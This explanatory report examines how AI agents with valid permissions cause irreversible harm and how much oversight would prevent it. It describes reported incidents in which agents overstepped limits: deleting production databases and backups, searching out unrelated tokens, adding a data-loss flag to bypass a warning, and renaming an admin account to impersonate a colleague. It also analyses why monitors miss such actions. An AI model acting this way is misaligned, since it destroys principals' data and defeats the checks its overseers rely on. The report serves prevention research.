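# Irreversible harm from authorised AI actions, and how far it can be prevented without continuous oversight

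## What do authorisation, irreversible harm and continuous oversight mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It can run commands, edit files, send messages or move money on somebody's behalf, usually over many steps and without asking at each one. An agent can do lasting damage using only permissions that somebody validly gave it, for example by deleting the only copy of a record or paying the wrong supplier. Discussion of the risks often focuses instead on agents that evade their restrictions or come under an attacker's control. The obvious remedy is to check every action before it takes effect, but this would remove most of the benefit of using agents, since people hand work to them largely so that they can stop watching. How far anyone can prevent permanent harm without continuous oversight is a practical question for companies that deploy agents. It is also a legal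 one, since Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems.

### How an agent acts

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its shared files by merging duplicates, removing old drafts and sorting the rest into folders. The company is the *principal*, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The agent is built around a language model, which can only produce text. The software running the model gives it a list of tools with descriptions, such as "list a folder", "move a file" or "delete a file". When the model outputs a request in the right format, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then produces its next request. Each request is a *tool call*, and most studies count an agent's actions in tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents by their tools, partly because a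 developer can observe tool calls even when it cannot see how its customers have built their agents.

The company's file server checks a credential, typically a secret key or a token, that the software attaches to the call. It has no information about the task. A token carries permissions, which the widely used OAuth standard calls scopes. One scope might allow reading files and another changing them. If the token is valid and the scope covers the operation, the server performs it. A *grant* is a particular permission given to an agent, including its scope and any expiry, and *revocation* is the withdrawal of a grant.

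In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out that the model only proposes a call, and the system around it has to decide whether to allow it. The system can draw no finer distinctions than the credential does. A scope for reading files cannot specify the purpose of the task or the documents it concerns, and it does not expire when the task is done. Newer extensions to OAuth let a token carry more detail about a transaction, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to turn "tidy up the shared drive" into terms a server can enforce. A grant to delete files anywhere on the drive therefore covers signed contracts as well as old drafts.

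### Two senses of authorisation

Now suppose the agent finds a folder named "2019 old", assumes it contains drafts and deletes it, but the folder held the only signed copies of the company's contracts. The deletion had *technical authorisation*, meaning that the server accepted it because the permission was valid. It lacked *intended authorisation*, which exists only when the principal meant to allow this action, on this target, with these effects. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same gap, where a delete call passes every credential check but goes beyond the files the user had in mind. An agent commits *overreach* when, in pursuing its assigned task, it does more than its principal meant to allow.

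An agent can leave the drive tidy and still have exceeded its authority. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that finishing a task does not establish that an agent stayed within the authority its user delegated. They also warn against treating one permission as another, since access to a document need not include authority to send it to anyone.

Systems check the first sense much better than the second. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) locates the difficulty at what it calls the commit point, the instant after which nobody can simply abort an action. Just before that point, a system can check whether the action follows the rules, such as staying under budget and touching only permitted files. This check gives a yes-or-no answer that someone can confirm later. But the system can only estimate whether the action does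 what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition. Later feedback is a poor substitute because the outcome affects people's judgement of what they had asked for. Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a payment standard that Mastercard and Google released in 2026. The standard cryptographically ties a purchase to an amount, a merchant and a time window, which is useful, but none of those is the buyer's intent.

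Their claim that nobody can ever confirm intent seems too strong for flagrant cases. The company can be certain that it did not want its contracts deleted, but it says so after the commit point, which is too late if there is no backup. Users seem aware of this problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people deciding on permissions care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it, as well as whether the rules allow it.

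Authorised actions can cause harm with or without the second kind of authorisation. The deletion of the lost contracts had only technical authorisation. But a manager might name the folder and order its deletion, and a court might ask for the contracts a month after the agent deletes it. That deletion would be authorised in both senses, and an agent that understood the manager's wishes perfectly would still have carried it out. An agent that breaks through an access control lacks even technical authorisation, and the remedy is better security.

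### Degrees of irreversibility

*Irreversible harm* is harm after which nobody can restore the earlier state, or can do so only at a prohibitive cost. Because that cost varies, irreversibility is a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives examples along the scale. An agent that creates a file can restore the earlier state by deleting it. An agent that books a ticket can cancel it for a fee. This is *compensation*, a later action that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. Unique data deleted without a backup can be neither restored nor compensated for. Several groups have turned this scale into formal classes for sorting tool calls.

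Full restoration takes more than an undo button. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- the principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A recycle bin meets all three conditions for a draft that nobody else has touched. If the agent instead moves the salary list into a folder that clients can open, moving it back takes a second, but anyone who opened it still knows the salaries, and a backup can't change that. Restoring a file can also do harm, because putting back yesterday's version can erase what a colleague wrote in it this morning.

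Researchers disagree about where common actions fall on the scale, most clearly in the case of email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification the same way. But Anthropic gives emailing a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Both sides are right about some emails. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis has gone to an employer. Both emails use the same tool, so the tool's name alone isn't enough to determine how reversible a call is.

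Whether a payment can be reversed also depends on time, and it can become irreversible while nobody is monitoring it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that banks sometimes catch a fraudulent payment soon enough to reverse it, whereas Zhai and colleagues count a settled transaction as irreversible.

Whether a harm can be undone is separate from how bad it is. Nobody can unsend a trivial email, while engineers may fully repair a system whose failure stopped a company's work for a day. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes how an automation company, Dayos, scored the two separately. Dayos rated every type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handled about 60%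 of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer's involvement. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the agent did not handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes.

The scheme is sensible, but its tiers pair low severity with full reversibility and high severity with limited reversibility, so a request that is trivial but permanent doesn't clearly fit any tier. Dayos also counts access requests as fully reversible. That is true under Waghmare and Sufi's third condition only if the person wrongly given access has not yet read anything.

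### When oversight acts

*Continuous behavioural oversight* means that people or machines check everything an agent does while it works. It is the most demanding way to supervise an agent. The alternatives differ mainly in when they take effect.

| Form | When it acts | In the file-tidying task |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Before the agent starts | The company lets the agent move files to an archive but not delete them |
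| Approval of each action | Between the proposed call and its execution | Every deletion waits for an employee's consent |
| Live monitoring | While the agent works | A program watches the calls and raises an alarm at a burst of deletions |
| Interruption | Whenever somebody steps in | An employee sees the wrong folder emptying and stops the agent |
| Review afterwards | Once the effects exist | An auditor reads the log on Friday |

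Limits set in advance include the *effect ceiling*, a limit on what an agent may bring about that nothing the agent does can raise. A card with a hard spending cap is an everyday example. An *approval gate* holds an action until a person or system allows it. That system is often an *automated monitor*, a separate program, frequently another AI model, that judges actions before or as they happen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) lists three common arrangements in current products: the user approves each action, a model reviews actions automatically, or the user writes standing rules beforehand. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a plan preview, which falls between advance limits and single approvals and shows the user the intended workflow before any consequential step. *Interruptibility* means that authorised people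 can pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point.

The division of oversight by timing is older than AI agents. The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the human supervisor of an automated process as someone who plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this account to agents and conclude that monitoring during the task scales worst. They would move much of the supervisor's effort to planning beforehand and learning afterwards, while keeping set conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back.

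Whether that can be enough depends on the distinction Manheim and Homewood draw between *control* and *oversight*. Control operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place at the level of policy and governance or comes after the event, and it mostly detects failures, remedies them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. On these definitions, an approval gate is control and Friday's audit is oversight. Few other writers separate the terms so strictly, and everyday usage calls all of it oversight. Their argument that oversight can prevent a failure only if it triggers some control still holds under the looser usage. An alarm about a burst of deletions saves nothing unless a person or program can stop the deletions in time. Review afterwards is also limited by whether what it finds can be reversed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*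 (2026) says that an agent that asks about an irreversible action after taking it offers "notification rather than control".

Public descriptions of agent systems give much more detail on monitoring agents than on stopping them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviews 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts. Monitoring traces, the records of what an agent did, were clearly visible in 37 of them. Only 6 made clear where a checkpoint sat in relation to the action, and 2 made recovery clear. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, so these counts are little guide to how often such controls exist. But an outsider reading these documents could rarely tell whether anyone was in a position to stop a harmful act.

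The controls an agent needs depend partly on its level of autonomy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Autonomy in this sense is a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step. Users also change how much autonomy they allow over time. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users had moved from approving actions towards watching and intervening, which works well for mistakes they can still repair.

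Irreversible acts have to be checked before they take effect, but nobody knows in advance which acts those will be. In the log of the tidied drive, the call that destroyed the contracts looks like the hundreds of harmless deletions around it, so anyone who wants to be sure of catching it has to check them all. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each reply, she is back to making every decision herself, and if she reviews only the overall pattern, she finds out too late. Shi and DiFranzo call reduced supervision "part of the product", *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can undermine the autonomy that gives agents their value, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. People asked to approve everything also tend to stop reading what they approve.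 A company that checks only some calls is relying on being able to identify the dangerous ones beforehand, or on having set things up so that the ones it misses do no permanent harm.

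## How can an authorised action cause irreversible harm?

People usually find out that an action was dangerous from the damage it did. Known cases show at least six ways a permitted action can go wrong, and a single incident often combines several. Most well-documented cases involve coding agents, which work on files and databases. Four incidents that made the news in 2026 are especially useful, although much of what is known about them comes from one party, and it isn't certain that one of them involved an agent.

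### The grant is broader than the task

A permission covers a kind of action, such as deleting files, while the harm depends on which file. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells a case from December 2025 in which a developer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, some routine maintenance to do. The agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders. The last, `~/`, is the user's entire home directory, and `rm -rf` deletes everything it is given without asking for confirmation. Within seconds the developer lost years of project files and family photos. The command also deleted the stored passwords that Claude Code, the program running the agent, needed to reach its service.

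The operating system allowed the command because the agent ran with the developer's permissions, which included deleting the home directory. Without its last item, the same command would have been routine cleanup. A permission that blocked one version and allowed the other would have had to name the folders, and few people write permissions in that much detail for a chore.

Some tools make the problem worse by requiring consent before anyone knows what it will cover. Older versions of Prisma, a widely used tool for managing databases, have an option called `--accept-data-loss`. Whoever adds it agrees to any loss the command causes. Madden (2026), who leads Prisma's engineering team, calls such options "blank cheques" in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. In Madden's account, a warning stops the command, the error message includes the option that bypasses the warning,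 and the agent adds it. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed at the live database.

Prisma's new version still lets an agent accept data loss, but only for the deletions listed in the current plan. Although Madden has a product to promote, the change ties consent more closely to the particular action.

### The agent is wrong about its target

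Engineers usually keep a live system, called production, separate from the copies used for testing. A command that is routine on a test copy can be ruinous in production. An agent tells the two apart by addresses, names and folder paths, which are easy to confuse.

In late July 2026, a developer was reworking a personal website with Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, running in Claude Code. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the developer connected the agent directly to the site's live database and let it explore the code, run commands and repair the database's structure and content by itself.

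The agent then ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database. To do this, older versions of Prisma replay the project's history of changes in a scratch database, called the shadow database. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt, because nothing important is supposed to be stored there. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an out-of-date history.

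This happened about ten minutes into the session and affected all 22 tables, including those for users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old history didn't contain them. The agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt, and Antipov adds that it came from backups and copies elsewhere.

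The database host accepted a valid credential, so technical authorisation was present. Intended authorisation was partly present too, since the developer wanted the agent to change this database but had not agreed to the effect. This account comes from the developer's own Reddit post, but Madden confirms the mechanism, and Prisma's documentation already included a warning never to give the same address for both databases.

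In September another developer reported a similar confusion, this time about files on a Windows computer. According to the fullest account, InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 folders that were really links to the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, the deletion followed the links and removed the live files they pointed to. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the fault was in a clean-up script that the agent had written.

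The deletion removed about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 were working files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. It also damaged the local repository of Git, the system that stores earlier versions of a project. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. It is unclear how much the developer recovered from elsewhere.

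The developer authorised a deletion and said in advance what it must not touch. The agent's script had valid file permissions but violated that instruction. This account rests on a single Reddit post that is no longer online.

Such mistakes can also happen without an obscure feature like Prisma's shadow database or Windows links. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a case in which the agent deleted the user's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup.

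### The agent does more than anyone asked

An agent can also identify its target correctly and still exceed its instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples adapted from the company's internal log of such behaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and it can be stored on one person's machine or, as a remote branch, on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, matched the old ones by a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

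Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent searched the list, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to somebody else. In other cases, an agent searched settings files for other credentials after a login error, or retried a failed software release with an option that skips the safety check.

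Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but takes initiative the user wouldn't approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The distinction is useful, but the "cancel my job" case falls between the two because the agent did not know which job the user meant and guessed. The shared computers may well have accepted the command, since the agent did have permission to cancel jobs.

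Overreach is hard to recognise because the user's request often contains something that looks like consent. Anthropic uses a second model to judge its agent's actions, and examined dangerous actions that this model had let through. In most cases, the model had correctly identified the danger but mistook a vague phrase for permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to a forced update that overwrites the project's shared history.

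### The PocketOS deletion

The best-known case of overreach in 2026 also involved overly broad permissions and a mistaken target. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars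 from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and by Crane's account its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, so the deletion had no intended authorisation. It still had full technical authorisation. Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system treated it like a request from any other program.

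The parties disagree about the token. Crane says he created it to add and remove web domains, that nothing warned him it could also delete data, and that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to get. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the agent had been "granted" a token with full permissions. That wording suggests that PocketOS gave the agent the token, but Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the agent found it on the machine.

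A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, except in a separate scheme for outside applications. Managing PocketOS's live domains would presumably have required access to production, and a token confined to production could still have deleted the production database. Railway's reply therefore doesn't resolve Crane's complaint on this point.

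Press accounts also conflict on how much data was recovered. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote in a first post that PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and had lost everything since. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* repeats that the company restored its database from this backup. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained even after Railway intervened.

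But Crane soon posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the post. Cooper says the recovery came 30 minutes after the two men made contact, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Crane was the injured party and had already contacted lawyers, so his confirmation is good evidence. The reports of a lasting gap probably describe the first weekend.

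The data survived because Railway kept separate off-site backups for disasters such as a fire. Crane didn't know these could help him, and for more than a day Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before destroying them, but the older route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

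The claims about what the agent did before it sent the request rest on Crane's account. He supports it with the agent's reply when asked to explain itself, in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The agent wrote this explanation afterwards, in reply to an angry question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request. When Tom's Hardware covered the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

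### The situation changes after the grant

Crane's token was much less dangerous while only people and fixed scripts used it. Although it could also delete volumes, they would have used it only to manage domains. It became dangerous when an agent that could search for credentials started working on the same machine, although nobody had changed the token. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's whole interface, which its engineers designed for scripts that do the same thing every time.

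The thing a permission covers can also change after the permission is given. Suppose an employee checks the folder "2019 old" on Monday, finds only drafts and tells the agent it may delete the folder. On Wednesday a colleague moves the signed contracts into it. On Thursday the agent deletes the folder, including the contracts. The employee's decision was correct when she made it, and the agent followed it exactly. Security engineers call this the gap between the time of check and the time of use. An expiry date on the permission would help only if it happened to pass before the agent reached the folder.

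Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a real case in which an agent wiped a production database using access that had been left available to it. A settings file in the agent's working folder contained the database's address, which the agent picked up automatically, without looking for credentials. The command that wiped the database would have done no damage if the file had contained a local address. The team had limited its automated release process to two safe database commands, but the agent was working in a separate session where that limit did not apply.

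The same problem arises in Claude Code when users change how they supervise it. Many users write standing rules that let the agent run any script without asking, which is convenient while they approve its other actions by hand. If they switch to auto mode, a model takes over the approvals, but the old rules would let the riskiest commands run without its review. Claude Code therefore drops the rules that Anthropic has listed as too broad when the user switches. Anthropic acknowledges that this list will always be incomplete.

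### Permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a company lets an agent order supplies without approval as long as each order stays under €1,000. The agent could then place twenty authorised orders of €900, committing the company to €18,000. If the goods are made to measure, the supplier may refuse to take them back. The company assumed that limiting each order would also keep the total down, but its system set no limit on the total.

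Information can leak in the same way. An agent may have permission to read the salary list, because it prepares a payroll summary, and to edit a page that clients can see. If it copies figures from the list to the page, a check that considers one call at a time will allow both the read and the edit, because each is authorised and the harm comes from combining them.

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. An agent could therefore write a destructive script as an ordinary edit and then run it with a command that looks harmless. To guard against this, Anthropic instructs its reviewing model to judge what the script will do, and to treat a chain of linked commands as one action.

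When one agent delegates a task to another, the instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so the task looks fully authorised to the second agent. Anthropic checks the task at handover, while it is still possible to see that an agent chose it.

None of the four incidents of 2026 is a clear example of harmless steps combining to cause harm. The September deletion comes closest, because making a test copy full of links was harmless and so was clearing out a test copy, but together they destroyed the originals. The agent would have avoided the damage if it had recognised the links, so this is mainly a case of a mistaken target.

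### The principal approves a mistake

Sometimes the principal understands and approves what the agent proposes, but the decision is wrong. For years, Prisma responded to certain database problems by offering to reset the database, with a plain warning that all data would be lost. Users only had to type "y" to accept, so Madden describes them as "one y away from disaster". He says that people, and later their agents, went ahead because the reset appeared as the next step in a process they trusted.

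A user who typed "y" while thinking of a test database was mistaken about the target. Another user might know the database was live but delete it anyway, believing that nobody needed the contents. That deletion has both technical and intended authorisation, like the manager's order to destroy contracts that a court later asks for. Asking for confirmation wouldn't prevent it, because the principal would confirm. Someone who approves without reading is a different problem, because they haven't knowingly agreed to anything.

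A principal can also knowingly accept a risk without expecting the harm. The developer in the July case chose to give the agent access to production. Madden admits that "lots of us do it anyway", especially on small projects, because it is convenient. That may have been a reasonable risk on a personal website with partial backups, but it wouldn't have been for PocketOS's customers.

### The Swedish television season

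Human error may fully explain the October incident, in which an AI agent reportedly wiped the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. The newspaper Aftonbladet broke the story, and *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the claims of the newspaper's unnamed sources. They said the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited material, and that the agent had permanently deleted the entire project, destroying hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about AI.

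TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had caused the deletion, that no AI was involved and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but editors have had to cut the season again, which pushed the premiere into 2027.

If Aftonbladet's sources are right, the production company gave the agent technical authorisation to work on the server. It isn't known what the company meant the agent to do there or how long the deletion took. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* suggests that the agent may have been managing files, based on the permissions it would have needed. Although TV4 has an interest in how the public sees the loss, a named executive reporting an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, and the case shouldn't count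 as an example of harm by an AI agent unless more evidence emerges.

The comparison is still useful because a person with valid access can cause the same loss that the newspaper attributed to an agent if the backup fails. The new cut will be a different edit of the same footage, so it compensates for the lost season without restoring it.

### Valid credentials, lost data

Access control worked as intended in the April, July and September incidents. Railway checked a token and found it valid, the July developer had supplied the database credentials, and Windows let a program delete files that its user was allowed to delete. Stronger authentication would not have prevented the harm, because each system correctly identified whose authority the agent was using. Tighter permissions could have prevented some of the damage, but the July developer wanted the agent to alter the live database and the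 September developer wanted it to delete files, and the agent could not have done either task without permission to do so.

The agent's authority often extended to the backups. At PocketOS, one request deleted both the database and the backups that Crane was counting on. The September deletion removed the versions stored in Git along with the working files. At DataTalksClub, an online course platform, a command that Claude Code ran in Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems, deleted two and a half years of student submissions. The command also deleted the automated snapshots, according to the platform operator's post, quoted in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. Any data that was recovered came from copies that the agent's command had not reached, such as Railway's off-site backups. Nine seconds, or even 103, also leaves very little time for anyone to notice and intervene.

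These incidents show how authorised actions go wrong, but not how often. People post about lost databases but rarely about uneventful sessions, and journalists choose the most dramatic posts. Coding agents probably dominate the record partly because their users post on Reddit and can tell when files are missing. A principal whose agent pays the wrong supplier or shows a client confidential information may have good reasons to keep quiet. Estimating what share of agents' actions is irreversible requires records of ordinary use, including the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

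## How much supervision would prevention require?

Even if an agent's actions very rarely cause permanent harm, the risk becomes a problem once the agent has made enough tool calls.

### How small risks add up

Suppose every tool call has the same small chance, p, of causing an irreversible loss, and the outcome of one call has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through N calls without a loss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance P of at least one loss is what remains:

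P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible loss, an agent that makes 10,000 calls has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. At 200 calls a day, it would make that many in 50 days. Keeping the overall chance under 1% across those 10,000 calls requires a per-call chance of about 1 in a million. For a company whose agents make a million calls in total, the same 1% limit requires a per-call chance of about 1 in 100 million.

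Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, give a version in which each action has its own probability. They warn that organisations often mistake a low error rate for a low overall risk, but they assume that the average risk per action stays above some minimum as the number of actions grows, which isn't always true. For example, an agent that makes ten times as many calls because it lists more folders is not ten times as dangerous.

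The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true of copies of one model. If a hundred copies of an agent tidy the drives of a hundred branch offices, and each finds a folder misleadingly named "2019 old", either most of them will probably delete it or almost none will. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes a year without losses more likely but a bad year much worse. In the extreme case, 10,000 calls all go wrong together or not at all. The chance of any loss is then only 1 in 10,000, but if it happened, there would be 10,000 losses.

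In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) found a mild form of this in the purchasing records of a multinational company. They simulated an agent that handled the routine steps of each purchase and left the uncertain ones to people. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gave an estimate that 35.4% of purchases would go through without an error, but the actual figure was 45.2%. The estimate was too low because purchases that stayed on the routine path tended to go well at every step.

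Correlated errors do more harm when one model checks another. If an agent errs once in 10,000 calls and a monitor independently misses one error in 100, only one call in a million goes wrong unnoticed. If the same inputs mislead both models, the rate of unnoticed errors could be close to one in 10,000.

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from models answering questions, not from monitors judging tool calls. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents built on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did no better than one agent alone. Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Part of this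 correlation comes from the way the study measures error. If three forecasters all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, they all miss by the same amount in the same direction, although none of them made a mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can seem to depend on each other merely because the same questions are hard for all of them. Whatever the cause of the correlation, if the calls that confuse the agent are also hard for the monitor, multiplying their error rates underestimates the chance that both will fail.

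### What a complete monitor would need

A monitor that prevented every irreversible loss would have to meet four conditions:

- it sees every route by which the agent can cause an effect;
- it reaches a verdict before the effect occurs;
- it knows the real state of the target and what the principal intended;
- it misses almost nothing.

The PocketOS deletion shows why every route matters, since a monitor that watched only Railway's dashboard would have seen nothing.

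The second condition rules out relying on tests before deployment or a review of the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, because agents are meant to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. It concludes that someone has to judge their actions as they happen. A deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS would have to be held until the monitor had decided whether to allow it. The argument applies less to limits on what an agent can do at all, because those limits don't require anyone to predict the sequence of actions that leads to a prohibited one.

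Knowing the target's real state is harder than reading the command. In July, a monitor would have needed to know which database the Prisma command pointed to, and in September, that the test copy contained links. Even with that information, it would sometimes have to ask what the principal wants.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, so it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. An administrator may rename accounts and send messages, so a monitor would have had to compare these actions with the task to see that anything was wrong.

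The same researchers had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents according to a written protocol. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief.

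A monitor that read the whole record could therefore catch many errors that agents ignore. The annotations suggest that an independent judge could have caught 74% of the failures and human review 33%. An AI model made these estimates, and nobody re-ran the tasks to check them. The runs also took place in sandboxes and changed no outside systems, so they are evidence about spotting mistakes rather than preventing permanent harm. In the other 27 runs, the record contained no contradiction before the failure, so a monitor would have needed information from outside the record.

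The accumulation formula shows what share of losses a monitor must catch. If an agent would cause a loss once in 10,000 calls, the monitor has to catch about 99% of those losses to keep the chance of any getting through below 1% over 10,000 calls, and about 99.99% over a million calls. If the monitor also stops one harmless call in a hundred, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for every loss the agent would cause.

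### When an agent can ask for help

An agent would need less supervision if it could recognise when to ask for it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out mathematically when that is possible. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, however small its scale. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trial and error, which doesn't work when a single error can't be undone.

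In their model, an agent faces T situations in sequence. In each one it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has a *payoff* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which equals its chance of getting through all T steps safely. Because each payoff takes the earlier steps into account, this calculation doesn't require the independence assumption of the accumulation formula.

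The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It can therefore learn only from the mentor.

The agent has two goals. One concerns *regret*, which is how much worse it does than its mentor:

regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps) − (agent's chance)

One goal is for total regret to shrink to zero as T grows. This is stricter than the standard in ordinary learning theory, which requires only that the average regret per step vanish and so allows the total risk to keep growing. The other goal is for the number of queries to be *sublinear* in T, meaning that the agent asks at a smaller and smaller share of steps. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps and 10,000 times in a hundred million is on track to meet this goal, but one that keeps asking at every tenth step is not.

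The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a in that situation. For any two situations x and x′, the assumption is:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

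The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do in this situation and copying what the mentor would do in the other one. The constant L limits how quickly that difference can grow as the situations become less alike.

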